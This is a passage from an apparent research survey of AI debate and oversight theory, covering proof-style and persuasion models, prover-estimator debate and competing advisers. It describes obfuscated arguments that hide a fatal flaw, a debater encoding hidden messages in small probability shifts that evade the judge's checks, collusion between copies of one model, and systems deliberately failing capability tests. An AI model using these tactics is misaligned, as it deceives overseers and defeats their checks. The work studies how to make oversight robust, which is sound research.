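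The senders also departed from the theory, in a way that helped the receivers. A minority showed their best balls when the urn was red but held them back when it was yellow, apparently because they didn't want to deceive anyone. When senders could show three balls out of 50, this group made up 17% of senders and earned about a fifth less than those who played to win. Largely because of such senders, a single ball chosen from 50 was far more informative than the theory predicted: the correlation between the colour of the urn and the best possible guess was 0.38 instead of 0.06. A debater trained to win would have no reason to hold back, so experiments with human senders may make selected evidence look more trustworthy than it would be in AI debate.

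Giving the judge some independent information can backfire. In *When Public Signals Backfire*, Chen and Jin (2026) model partly naive receivers who also see a public signal related to the sender's private fact. When the signal is favourable, receivers think better of a silent sender, so the sender has less reason to disclose, and receivers can end up knowing less than they would have without the signal. The loss is greatest when the signal is accurate enough to change their beliefs but too noisy to replace what the sender would have disclosed. In a laboratory experiment, senders did disclose less as the signal became more favourable.

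In all these experiments, the receiver heard from only one sender. Suppose an opponent who wanted a low answer in the urn game could also show one of the 50 balls. The opponent could almost always find a D, which is as typical of a yellow urn as an A is of a red one. A receiver who took both balls at face value would go back to 50%, which is the correct belief, but would still have learned nothing about the urn.

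## Does honesty win at equilibrium, and can the honest debater afford it?

In the proof models, the honest side wins at equilibrium, but its winning strategy may take more computing power than any debater has. The persuasion models leave out computing limits. Their problem is that one game can have several equilibria, including some in which the judge learns nothing.

### One value or several equilibria

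In a proof model, the judge's procedure is part of the rules, and only the debaters make choices. Their game is zero-sum, so every equilibrium gives Alice the same probability of winning. To show that the honest side wins in every equilibrium, theorists therefore need to find only one strategy with which it beats every opponent.

In a persuasion model, the judge is a third player who wants to reach the right verdict. The debaters' interests are still opposed, but the whole game is no longer zero-sum, because the judge's payoff can rise while the debaters' combined payoff stays the same. As in Milgrom's game between a salesman and a buyer, the game can then have a Nash equilibrium in which the judge ignores the debaters and they write nothing informative, even if they could have proved everything.

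A judge that learns alongside the debaters is a player in this sense. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a judge that trains together with a single adviser, the prover. The judge is rewarded for answering correctly, and the prover is rewarded when the judge says "yes", whatever the truth. The paper compares eight versions of the game, which differ in who chooses a strategy first and when the players see the question. A complete and sound way of checking proofs is an equilibrium in only three of them. If the judge knows the question and its answer before choosing a strategy, it can just give that answer every time. If it doesn't, the result depends on who moves first.

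| Who settles on a strategy first | What happens at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| The judge | The judge's checks are always complete and sound |
| Neither | They may be, but the judge may also ignore the prover |
| The prover | The prover tells the judge nothing |

The last row follows from the prover's penalty, which is −ln v, where v is the probability the judge gives to "yes". Suppose half of all claims are true. If the prover says nothing useful, v is always 0.5 and the penalty is 0.69. If its messages move the judge to 90% on half the questions and to 10% on the rest, the average penalty rises to 1.20. Bayesian persuasion has the same order of play, but the prosecutor shared some information there because a conviction required the judge's belief to cross a threshold.

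When the judge moves first, it can commit to accepting only valid proofs, and the prover's best reply is to supply one whenever one exists. Anil and colleagues show that every equilibrium of this judge-first game is also a Nash equilibrium of the game without commitment, so commitment here rules out bad outcomes without creating new ones. The result assumes that the judge can carry out a complete and sound set of checks.

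In one of their experiments, the judge had to decide whether a picture contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the judge learned to look there. If the picture had no plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch, and the judge rejected it. Judges trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

Later work proves the same equivalence for related games. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) covers language models, and *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) covers a version in which a separate translator reworks a solver's answer. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) extends the result to several provers, but the provers share a goal, so the game is not a debate. In all of these results, the judge commits to the best rule available to it, and a frozen reward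 model may not be that rule.

### A winning strategy that nobody can afford

The value of a game depends on every possible strategy, including those that require too much computation for anyone to carry out. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters can run a quick test to learn that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice splits the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither contains one. Under the halving rules, Bob has to pick the range where she is wrong, and then do the same for each smaller range. If he could do this reliably, he would find a factor within about 1,000 rounds. But no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer factor such numbers in a reasonable time.

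Bob would win this debate every time if he had unlimited computing power. Realistically, he can only guess, and he will almost certainly end up disputing a range that contains no factor. He then loses, even though both debaters knew from the start that Alice was wrong.

Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that obfuscated arguments of this kind appeared in debates between people in 2020. The debaters argued about physics problems before judges who had passed a critical reasoning test but had got at least one easier physics question wrong. Barnes and Christiano kept changing the rules to block dishonest tactics. They made debaters list their claims explicitly after liars were evasive, and they added cross-examination after liars exploited ambiguous words. But a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and Barnes and Christiano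 found no rule that stopped this. As far as they could tell, such an argument could be built for every physics question they were studying.

Their recipe is easiest to follow in logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement, A, that has a 50% chance of being true as far as anyone can tell, such as "a certain digit of π, too remote for anyone to compute, is even". She then makes two claims:

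- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Together the two claims imply F. Exactly one of them is false, but neither debater knows which. Alice can split each claim the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. If Bob disputes a claim at random, he will be wrong 1,023 times out of 1,024.

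A subclaim about the digits of π would not fool anyone in an argument about physics. In practice, Barnes and Christiano therefore advise the liar to choose a subclaim that sounds relevant, is probably true if the liar's answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong.

The judge can't solve the problem by rejecting long and intricate arguments, because honest arguments can look the same. Two honest arguments from the physics debates had around 30 parts each with less than half of the structure filled in, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single part to side with the honest debater. Almost all the parts that the judge checks in a dishonest argument are correct, compared with all of them in an honest one.

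Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring trick itself would defeat debate, because an honest debater could explain that finding factors is hard, so Bob's failure to name one proves little. In physics, however, the honest debater may sense from long experience that an argument is taking the wrong approach, yet be unable to convey this to a layperson.

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify any conclusion supported by a human-understandable argument, even an exponentially long one. They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions in MA, a version of NP in which the judge may toss coins. MA covers arguments short enough for the debater to write out in full, as doubly-efficient debate requires. They regard this as a serious restriction, because experts can have good reason to be 90% confident in many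 answers that they couldn't justify step by step to a layperson in a reasonable time.

### Letting the opponent be unsure

The factoring debate is unfair to Bob because he has to say exactly where the error is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* removes this requirement. Alice, the prover, still breaks the claim down, but Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong.

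1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on the answers to earlier ones.
4. A computer draws an answer to each subclaim from Bob's probabilities and works out whether these answers make the claim true (1) or false (0). If Alice said "too low", she earns this result minus Bob's probability for the claim. If she said "too high", she earns the opposite amount, and if she said "about right", she earns nothing.
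5. Alice picks a subclaim, which becomes the new claim, and the debaters return to step 2.
6. In the last round the judge checks the remaining claim directly, and Alice's reward depends on the judge's answer instead of the computer's draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice earns. The stakes grow by a fixed factor ρ each round, so a late exposure of Bob's errors outweighs anything he gained earlier. Alice also earns a small starting reward if an answer drawn from Bob's first probability matches hers.

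Take a short debate in which Alice splits a claim into ten subclaims, the judge checks one of them, and ρ is 2. The starting reward is then worth 1/4, and the stakes are 1/2 in step 4 and 1 in the final check. Suppose that the claim is false because one subclaim is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob says that the claim has no chance of being true and that each subclaim has a 90% chance. These estimates are consistent, because he can specify that exactly one of the ten is always false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks, her best hope is to say that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if it is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she earns

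0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Under the older rules, Bob would have had to name the false subclaim and would have lost nine times out of ten. Now he can admit his uncertainty, and Alice gains nothing from the obfuscated argument.

Bob can also misuse this freedom by denying a true claim. How much that costs him depends on how the argument fits together.

| Original claim | Subclaims that must be true | Bob's estimates for the claim and each subclaim | Alice's average reward |
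|---|---|---|---|
| False, with one hidden flaw | All ten | 0% and 90% | 0 |
| True | All ten | 100% and 100% | 0.25 |
| True | All ten | 0% and 90% | 0.1 |
| True | Any six of the ten | 100% and 100% | 0.25 |
| True | Any six of the ten | 0% and 50% | 0.5 |

If the claim holds only when all ten subclaims are true, Bob does better by lying, because Alice earns 0.1 instead of 0.25. If six true subclaims are enough, he has to maintain that at least five are false. His estimates are then so far off that he does worse by lying than by telling the truth.

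### Why the argument has to be stable

An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in Bob's overall probabilities for the subclaims can cause an error of at most ρε in the probability that his estimates imply for the claim. The argument that needs six subclaims out of ten has a ρ of 2, and the one that needs all ten has a ρ of 10.

The guarantees concern Alice's average reward. Let d be the number of times that the debaters split a claim.

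- **Completeness.** If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, however powerful.
- **Soundness.** For any strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to at most Pr(Alice's answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η. The margin η can be as small as the designer likes, but Bob's computing costs grow with 1/η².

If Alice is right 70% of the time, she therefore earns at most 70% of the honest minimum, plus η. Soundness doesn't require stability. If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol may reject it, but instability doesn't help her get a false claim accepted.

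Stability matters more as arguments get longer. Splitting a claim into ten parts six times produces a million small claims. If each level needs only six of the ten parts, honest Alice can earn at least 1/2⁷, or 1/128, of the final stake. If each level needs all ten, as in the contract that fails because of a single bad clause, the guarantee falls to one ten-millionth. Alice's honesty would then have little effect on training, and developers would do about as well by checking steps at random.

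The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original definition of stability. That definition limited Bob's error in the conditional probability of each subclaim, given his answers to the earlier ones. The corrected definition limits his error in the marginal probability, which is the probability of each subclaim taken by itself. The difference matters because Bob can make his errors coincide. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and Bob says there is a 5% chance that all ten are false together. He is off by only 5 percentage points on each subclaim and on the claim. But once the first subclaim has come out false, he gives the second no chance of being true, an error of 100 points. The old definition therefore excluded this lie and covered only lies in which every conditional probability was nearly right. If each of those is within 5 points, the chance that five or more subclaims fail is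 below 0.01%, so arguments looked far more stable than they were. Three of the authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found the mistake and repaired the proof.

The paper is only partly corrected. Its main theorem still requires ρ = 1/2, which would mean that errors shrink on the way up. Under the corrected definition, ρ can't be below 1 because Bob can always make his errors coincide. The proofs use bounds that allow for this. The theorem that enough independent evidence makes an argument stable also still has ρ = 1/2 in its conclusion. Its approach is to replace each human judgement with a majority vote over several pieces of evidence. The judge would need to know that the pieces are independent, and asking people more questions can't establish that.

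In an online discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes praised the mathematics but said that the protocol didn't solve the examples from 2020. Her problem had been to distinguish honest arguments that are long and fragile from obfuscated ones, and this protocol rejects both. She would prefer a protocol that could recognise when the debaters would have been able to find a flaw if one existed. For example, mathematicians can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma in the proof of a primality test is correct, but they can't tell which range contains a factor. Irving agreed and added that later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem.

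Irving also said that Alice and Bob need to be the same model or similar models. If Alice is much stronger, she may know where her argument is flawed while Bob can't sensibly estimate the risk of a flaw. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, pointed out that people's biases could put Bob at a disadvantage. If people rate cheerful claims as too probable, their judgements will be inconsistent, so Bob must either disagree with them or contradict himself, and Alice can exploit both. Irving replied that some protocols might withstand certain kinds of systematic error, but that such errors remained a big issue.

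### Can training find the equilibrium?

The soundness guarantee lets Bob choose his strategy in response to Alice's, so the matching solution concept is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and the other player chooses the best reply. If Alice leads and stable arguments are available for nearly all questions, she answers nearly all of them correctly in every approximate equilibrium. This does not contradict the finding of Anil and colleagues that the prover should not move first, because in their game the judge replies to the prover, while in prover-estimator debate the judge's scoring rule is already set and the opponent replies.

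The paper recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against an opponent playing close to his best reply. It also suggests checking Alice's average reward, since a value well below the honest minimum is a sign that something has gone wrong. A high reward is harder to interpret, because Alice would also earn one if Bob had trained badly.

The proof shows that an efficient Bob exists, but not how to train him. It constructs him by starting with arbitrary estimates, finding a way Alice could tell them from the truth, correcting them, and repeating this until she no longer can. Each correction uses the true answers, which on hard questions would take exponential computation to obtain. Even this Bob is efficient only if Alice splits each claim into few parts, because the computation he needs includes a factor of 2^(2q), where q is the number of subclaims.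 For ten subclaims, that factor is about a million.

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies how players could learn to debate when the number of possible statements is extremely large. It measures learning by regret, how much more a player would have earned by always playing the strategy that was best in hindsight. In a zero-sum game, if both players' average regret approaches zero, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

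They assume that each player can use an optimiser that returns the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. Exact best replies are not enough, because no efficient learner that relies on them can in general keep its regret below about √N. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always gives the best reply to the opponent's past moves becomes predictable. Adding random noise to the rewards before looking for the best reply solves this and limits total regret over T debates to about √(T ln N). If a statement is 1,000 bits long, N is 2^1000, and average regret falls to 0.1 per debate after roughly 70,000 debates, ignoring constant factors. With exact replies alone, reaching that level could take an impossibly large number of debates.

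However, this result depends heavily on the optimiser. In the factoring debate, Bob's best reply is to name the range that contains the factor, so an optimiser would have to factor the number to find that reply. Chen and colleagues count each call to the optimiser as a single step, which leaves out the computation that makes obfuscated arguments a problem. Another limitation is that their guarantee applies to average play over all of training. Developers normally deploy the final model, which may still be cycling between strategies even when the average is close to equilibrium.

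They also ran a small experiment in which GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 reading questions. The judge picked the right answer more often when there was noise in both its feedback and the debaters' choice of words (one-sided p = 0.045). This was the best of three variants, so the evidence is weak, and the models didn't learn from one debate to the next. In an early attempt to train language models in prover-estimator debate, the incentives in training didn't match those in the theory.

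### Debaters who want something else as well

In both kinds of model, debaters usually care only about winning. A debater with another aim can pursue it without lying or losing. Suppose Alice has to show that a bridge is unsafe, and also wants the judge to blame poor maintenance. She can pick true evidence of danger that also suggests neglect. The zero-sum game has one value, but many strategies may achieve it, and the reward for winning gives Alice no reason to prefer one over another. Even a weak second aim can then decide which one she uses.

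Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, measured how much Alice could convey in this way in doubly-efficient debate with noisy human answers. The judge in that protocol must tolerate small errors in the probabilities Alice states. If she knows the answer to a yes-or-no question outside the debate, she can signal it by shifting all her probabilities up by a small amount Δ for yes, or down by Δ for no. Holland and colleagues prove that shifts smaller than 1/(2400K) leave her chance of winning almost unchanged, where K is the task's sensitivity to noise. For K = 1, this limit is about 0.04 percentage points.

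Each report reveals little, but the information in the record grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until the record almost fully reveals the hidden answer. At the largest shift that is safe for Alice, this takes on the order of six million steps. A judge who checked any one of her reports would find it accurate enough, and the verdict would still be correct.

Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge the average error over a window of recent steps as well as the error in a single step. Averaging over W steps can reveal shifts about √W times smaller, so a window of 10,000 steps makes the check about 100 times more sensitive. Reviewing the window takes the judge more work. The check also catches only errors that are mostly in one direction. Alice could vary the direction of her shifts in a pattern so that they cancelled out, and someone who knew the pattern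 could still read the message.

Persuasion models can represent such a debater directly, because the modeller chooses what each party wants. But the judge in those models knows each party's aims and uses them to interpret the evidence. To do that here, the judge would have to know Alice's hidden aim.

In the proof models, soundness depends on Bob trying to beat Alice, so his other aims matter more than hers. If the debaters are copies of one model and both would rather see a false claim accepted than win, Bob can let Alice's errors pass. Neither the zero-sum reward nor the soundness theorem protects the judge against this collusion.

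## Can one model combine limited computation with strategic evidence?

Several models combine parts of the two theories by limiting what the judge can take in and letting interested parties influence what it learns. None covers obfuscated arguments, whose flaws even the debaters can't find.

### A disclosure game in the founding paper

The 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues that introduced the complexity-theory model of debate also contains a disclosure game. In its experiment with handwritten digits, the debaters could withhold pixels but not forge them, so every pixel was hard evidence. When the liar had to name a digit in advance, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% with six random pixels to 88.9% with six chosen by the debaters. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%, still well above the accuracy with six random pixels.

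The judge in this game was designed to neglect selection. It learned from randomly chosen pixels and interpreted the debaters' pixels as if they were random too. A judge that accounted for selection could have treated a debater's omissions as evidence. If a debater claims that a 5 is an 8 but never reveals a pixel from the strokes that only an 8 has, there are probably none to reveal. Irving and colleagues kept the judge fixed because training it alongside the debaters would have required knowing the right answers, and debate is supposed to work without them.

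### Rules for a judge who hears two arguments

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) asked how a judge with little time should interpret evidence selected by debaters. Suppose five expert reports assess whether a bridge is safe. Each favours either Alice or Bob, and the right verdict is the one that most reports support. The debaters know all five reports, but each can show only genuine ones that favour their own side. The judge has time to read only two. The aim is to find the rule that gives the wrong verdict in the fewest of the 32 possible patterns of reports.

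| Procedure | Best rule | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice shows two reports | Alice wins if both come from reports 1–3 or both from 4–5 | 4 |
| Both show one at the same time | Bob wins if his report is next to Alice's, with the five arranged in a circle | 5 |
| Alice shows one, then Bob replies | Bob wins if he gives an approved reply | 3 |

In the last procedure, the approved replies are as follows.

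| Alice shows report | Bob must reply with report |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

If Alice shows report 1 and Bob replies with report 3, the judge takes this as an admission that report 2, which nobody has shown, favours Alice. A judge who only counted the reports shown would see one on each side in 30 of the 32 patterns, and tossing a coin in those cases would give the wrong answer in 15 of them on average.

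The best rule looks inconsistent because whichever of reports 1 and 3 Alice shows first beats the other. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule has this feature, even though the reports are independent and equally important. They also found signs that people reason in a similar way. They asked 58 students to imagine debating which of two television channels was better against an opponent who had cited a report on Tuesday's programmes. About 69% thought a report on Wednesday would be a better reply than one on Thursday, although the two were equally informative.

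The judge doesn't have to commit to the best rule, because following it is also an equilibrium when the judge decides after hearing the debate. But there are other equilibria, including a natural one with seven wrong verdicts.

Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a procedure that never fails. Alice lists three reports that she claims favour her, and Bob wins if he can show that one of them favours him. If most of the reports do favour Alice, she can list three that Bob can't refute. Otherwise, any list of three contains a false entry that Bob can expose. The judge looks at one report at most, even with 1,001 reports and a list of 501. The procedure works because Alice can make a claim that goes beyond the evidence she shows and Bob can refute it, as in the proof models.

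### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, developed the digit game into a general model called feature debate.

1. The world consists of features, which are numbers between 0 and 1. Both debaters know all of them.
2. The question asks for the value of f, a function of the features that also lies between 0 and 1. Each debater gives an answer.
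3. The debaters take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. Chance decides who starts.
4. The judge estimates f from its prior and the 2N features it has seen.
5. Each debater's payoff is the distance between the opponent's answer and the judge's estimate, minus the distance between its own answer and the estimate.

Kovařík and Carey assume that debaters report features truthfully, because an opponent could point out a lie and the judge could check that one feature. The judge updates correctly on each feature but ignores that an interested party chose it, much as people do in experiments on selection neglect.

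Whichever debater gave the higher answer tries to raise the estimate, and the other tries to lower it. Let L be the final estimate if the debater who wants a low estimate speaks last, and U the final estimate if the debater who wants a high one does:

L = max min … max min (judge's estimate)

U = min max … min max (judge's estimate)

Speaking last is never a disadvantage, so L ≤ U. Averaged over who starts, a debater's payoff is the opponent's distance from the interval [L, U] minus the debater's own distance from it. The optimal answers are therefore exactly those inside the interval, and the true answer may lie outside it.

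If f depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal all of them alone. The judge then learns the true value whatever the opponent does, so L and U both equal the truth and honesty is the only optimal strategy. The judge hears 2N features in total, but the guarantee covers only N because a debater who dislikes the truth won't help reveal it. With N + 1 relevant features, the guarantee can fail completely.

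**Conjunction.** Suppose a patient has a disease if and only if four genetic markers are all present, and each marker independently occurs in 1% of people. This patient has all four, and each debater may reveal three facts. The honest debater reveals three markers, which raises the judge's estimate from one in 100 million to one in 100. The opponent reveals the patient's height and eye colour, which don't change the estimate. The only optimal answer is therefore 0.01, although the true answer is 1. If the markers were rarer, the error would be closer to 1.

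A judge who took into account that debaters choose which evidence to show would avoid this mistake. The opponent knows every marker and could have won by showing that one was absent. Since it didn't, the judge can conclude that all four are present. The proof models reach the same conclusion through a rule that Bob loses if he can't name a missing marker.

**Exclusive-or.** Suppose the question is whether an odd number of N + 1 features equal 1, and each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Seeing all but one of them gives no information about the answer. The judge's estimate stays at 0.5 unless one debater can reveal every relevant feature, so both debaters answer 0.5. The true value is always 0 or 1, so the error is 0.5 in every possible world. In the conjunction example, the error is large only for the rare patients who have all four markers, because a debater can show in one turn that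 any other patient is missing a marker.

Suspicion is less useful here, since no single feature favors either side. Halving would solve the problem. Alice would say whether each half of the list has an odd number of 1s, and Bob would pick the half where she was wrong. After 20 rounds of this, the judge would need to check only one of a million features. Feature debate doesn't allow such claims about groups of features, but Kovařík and Carey suggest adding them as an especially promising improvement.

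A liar can also stall by using up the honest debater's turns. Suppose the answer depends on an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix. If the liar reveals the problem, the judge's estimate falls to 0 until the honest debater reveals the fix. In the vacation debate, the missing passport is such a problem and the expedited service is its fix. If each fix has three parts and each debater has ten turns, the liar needs to raise only four problems, because answering them all would take 12 turns. The 2018 protocol guards against this by treating a debater who switches to a new argument as having conceded the old one.

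### A test for a failing debate

When both answers lie between L and U, the debater who speaks last gains a payoff equal to the distance between the two answers. If speaking order greatly affects the result, the interval must be wide, and at least one optimal answer must be wrong by half the interval's width or more. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest reversing the order to test whether a debate tracks the truth.

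In an extreme case, the judge must decide whether an odd number of ten features equal 1. Each feature has only a 1% chance of being 1, but here all ten are. The judge initially estimates a 9% probability that the number is odd. As the debaters reveal relevant features one at a time, the estimate changes to 92%, then 7%, then 93%. The judge is confident each time, and the last debater to speak determines the final estimate.

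The digit game shows the same pattern.

| Version of the digit game | Honest side wins when it starts | Honest side wins when the liar starts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels, liar names a digit | 87.4% | 90.4% |
| 6 pixels, liar doesn't name a digit | 67.4% | 81.5% |
| 4 pixels, liar names a digit | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| 4 pixels, liar doesn't name a digit | 51.0% | 68.4% |

When the liar must name a digit, the order changes the result by about 3 percentage points. Otherwise it changes the result by 14 to 17 points, and the honest player wins less often.

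A large effect of speaking order is a warning sign, but the test can miss serious failures. In the disease example and in the exclusive-or example with equally likely values, L and U are the same, so the order makes no difference even though the answer is badly wrong.

The order problem doesn't arise when features are independent pieces of evidence for or against a claim, because each debater reveals its strongest pieces. In Heckett and Conitzer's example, one economist has ten supporting cases and the other has three. If each case doubles the odds that the economist citing it is right, all 13 cases together would make the judge 99% sure that the first economist is right. If each economist may cite up to three cases, the judge stays at 50%, and with up to five it reaches 80%. With the five-case limit, a judge who knew that only the economist who was right could find five cases would be certain.

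Debates also do well when each feature matters less than the one before. If each matters half as much and each statement reveals one binary digit, 100 rounds bring the error below 0.1% of the largest possible difference between two worlds. Doubly-efficient debate with noisy human answers likewise works best when small changes in the answers have little effect on the result.

### Advisers with different aims

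*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) replaces debaters who want to win with advisers who care about what the judge does. Suppose a doctor is choosing between three drugs and can consult three AI advisers, each sponsored by a different drug's maker. Each adviser values the patient's health as the doctor does, but gets a bonus of 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. No adviser shares the doctor's aims exactly, but the average of their payoffs is the doctor's payoff plus 0.1, whichever drug the doctor prescribes.

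In general, Collina and colleagues require that some weighted average of the advisers' payoffs comes close to the judge's own. For every action a and state of the world y,

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Here u is the judge's payoff, the U's are the advisers' payoffs, the weights are non-negative and sum to one, and c is a constant. Geometrically, the judge's payoff function lies near the convex hull of the advisers' functions. The judge doesn't need to know the weights.

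The game extends Bayesian persuasion to long conversations in which both sides may have private information. Each adviser commits to a rule for how it will respond at every point, much as a company does when it deploys a model with fixed weights. The judge sees these rules, talks privately to each adviser for a set number of rounds and then acts.

Their first theorem concerns cases where one perfectly aligned adviser could lead the judge to the best action. In every Nash equilibrium, the judge then does at most 2ε worse than with that adviser. To see why, suppose the judge would do better if one adviser became fully honest. The judge would act on the information in the same way whichever adviser provided it. That would raise the judge's payoff and therefore the advisers' average payoff, so at least one adviser would gain by becoming honest. In equilibrium no adviser can gain by changing its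 rule, so the judge must already be doing as well as an honest adviser would allow.

Another theorem covers a judge who makes small random errors and reports its current expectations in each round. It assumes that the judge's information and the advisers' information are substitutes, meaning each is less valuable to someone who already has the other. The guarantee is still approximately optimal, but with two possible actions, the published bound requires about 4 × 10¹⁶ rounds to reach estimates within 0.05 of the truth in 99% of cases. Much shorter conversations may work in practice.

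The third main theorem requires no assumption about how information is distributed. The judge evaluates all the advisers in advance and then talks only to the best one. The judge would choose an adviser who became fully aligned, so the argument from the first theorem applies again.

These theorems give no useful guarantee when debaters care only about winning. If Alice wants the judge to accept a claim and Bob wants the judge to reject it, neither their payoffs nor any weighted average of them depends on whether the claim is true. The smallest possible ε is then 1/2, so the theorems guarantee only a loss of at most 2ε = 1, which is always true when the payoff ranges from 0 to 1.

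A small shared interest in the truth changes this. Suppose each debater gets 1 for winning and an extra 0.01 if the verdict is correct. The debaters' average reward for winning is the same whoever wins, so their average payoff varies only with whether the verdict is correct. Collina and colleagues note that the weights on the debaters' payoffs don't have to sum to one, so large enough weights recover the judge's payoff exactly. In an exact equilibrium, the judge then does as well as with an aligned adviser. But if each debater could still gain 0.001 by changing its strategy, the guarantee only limits the judge's loss to 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, or ten percentage points of accuracy. Training would have to come very close to equilibrium for such a weak shared interest to help.

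The result also depends on the debaters committing to rules for what they say. These rules may depend on the truth, and the judge knows them. Without commitment, debaters arguing about a hidden coin can say the same things however the coin landed. Fixed weights stop a deployed model's rule from changing, but the judge may still not know what the rule is.

Collina and colleagues tested the convex-hull condition by giving one language model 100 paraphrases of a prompt and treating each version as a separate adviser. The best weighted average of the advisers had about 52% less mean squared error than the best single adviser on ethical judgements and 71% less on film ratings. This suggests that a combination of many imperfect models can come closer to a target than any one of them alone. However, the condition as stated limits the largest error, while the experiment measured the average squared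 error. The advisers were also variants of one model and had no strategic reason to mislead anyone.

### Paying for a correct answer

Pablo Azar and Silvio Micali introduced rational proofs in 2012, replacing the opponent with a payment to the prover. In *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2015), the prover may lie, but only to increase its payment. *Structural Complexity of Rational Interactive Proofs* (2023) defines a proof as successful if every message that maximises the prover's expected reward leads the judge to the right answer.

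Counting primes shows how a payment can do this. A prover states what share, p, of the numbers up to 16 are prime. The judge picks one of the numbers at random, checks whether it is prime and pays

1 − (p − x)²

where x is 1 if the number is prime and 0 if it isn't. The expected payment is highest when p is the true share, 6/16. The judge makes one check and needs no opponent.

The weakness is that the prover may lose almost nothing by lying. A prover who claims 7 primes instead of 6 loses 0.004 on average. For the numbers up to 2^100, an error of one prime loses the prover about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which no training process could detect. Researchers call the loss from a wrong answer the utility gap. This payment rule would also do little to expose one bad clause in a contract of 10,000, because a prover who falsely claimed that every clause was fine would lose only 10⁻⁸.

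Azar and Micali proved that rational proofs with one prover can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE, the same class as ordinary interactive proofs. Chen and colleagues showed that several provers can settle more, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, even if the utility gap must stay above a constant. Their judge cross-checks the provers' answers. In *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018), the provers may agree on a joint strategy in advance, and the answer is still correct if that strategy maximises their expected payment. Collusion is therefore harmless in this model only if its purpose is to earn more. *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (2017) is closer to debate because its provers don't act as a team. *Neural Interactive Proofs* suggests, as future work, training neural networks in such games.

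### Abilities that can be hidden but not faked

Bergemann and colleagues treat a system's ability as hard evidence, because a strong system can fail a test on purpose but a weak one can't pass it. Suppose a developer wants to give a weak system a spending limit of $60 and a stronger but less trustworthy one a limit of $50. The stronger system would deliberately fail the test to get the higher limit. The limits therefore can't fall as demonstrated ability rises.

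If more capable systems are better aligned, testing lets the developer do as well as if it knew every system's ability, but if they are worse aligned, testing does no better than giving every system the same limit. By the same reasoning, a debater that gets a higher reward for reporting no flaw than for exposing one will hide from the judge how well it can find flaws.

Bergemann and colleagues also show how rewards can set two biased agents against each other. Both agents know the ideal action, but one prefers a higher action and the other a lower one. If the developer knows exactly how the biases are related, it can make each agent's reward depend on the gap between their actions, even without knowing how large the biases are. When one agent's bias is +1 and the other's is −1, these rewards can cut their total squared error from 2 to 0.02. Making the rewards more sensitive to the gap reduces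 the error further. A developer is unlikely to know the relationship between the biases so precisely, and Bergemann and colleagues leave the general case open.

In another of their examples, a weak monitor oversees a strong agent and can see the agent's bias but not the ideal action. Suppose the monitor's bias is 0.1 and the agent's is 0.3. If the monitor can only approve or block the agent, it approves, and the human's expected squared error is 0.09. If the monitor can set the agent's rewards, the error falls to 0.01. But if the agent has no bias, approving it gives an error of zero, while setting its rewards pulls it towards the monitor's bias and gives an error of 0.01. More powerful oversight therefore helps only when the monitor is better aligned than the agent.

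### What each model leaves out

| Model | What limits the judge | Does the judge allow for the parties' incentives? | What limits the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit game | Sees 4 or 6 pixels and makes errors | No | A search that approximates best play |
| Five reports | Sees two reports | Yes, through the rule | Nothing except the ban on forgery |
| Feature debate | Sees 2N features | No | Nothing except the ban on forgery |
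| Competing advisers | Has a fixed number of rounds | Yes | The length of the conversation |
| Rational proofs | Has polynomial time | Yes, through the payment | Nothing |
| Hidden abilities | Can't see the agents' aims or abilities | Yes | What each agent knows and can do |

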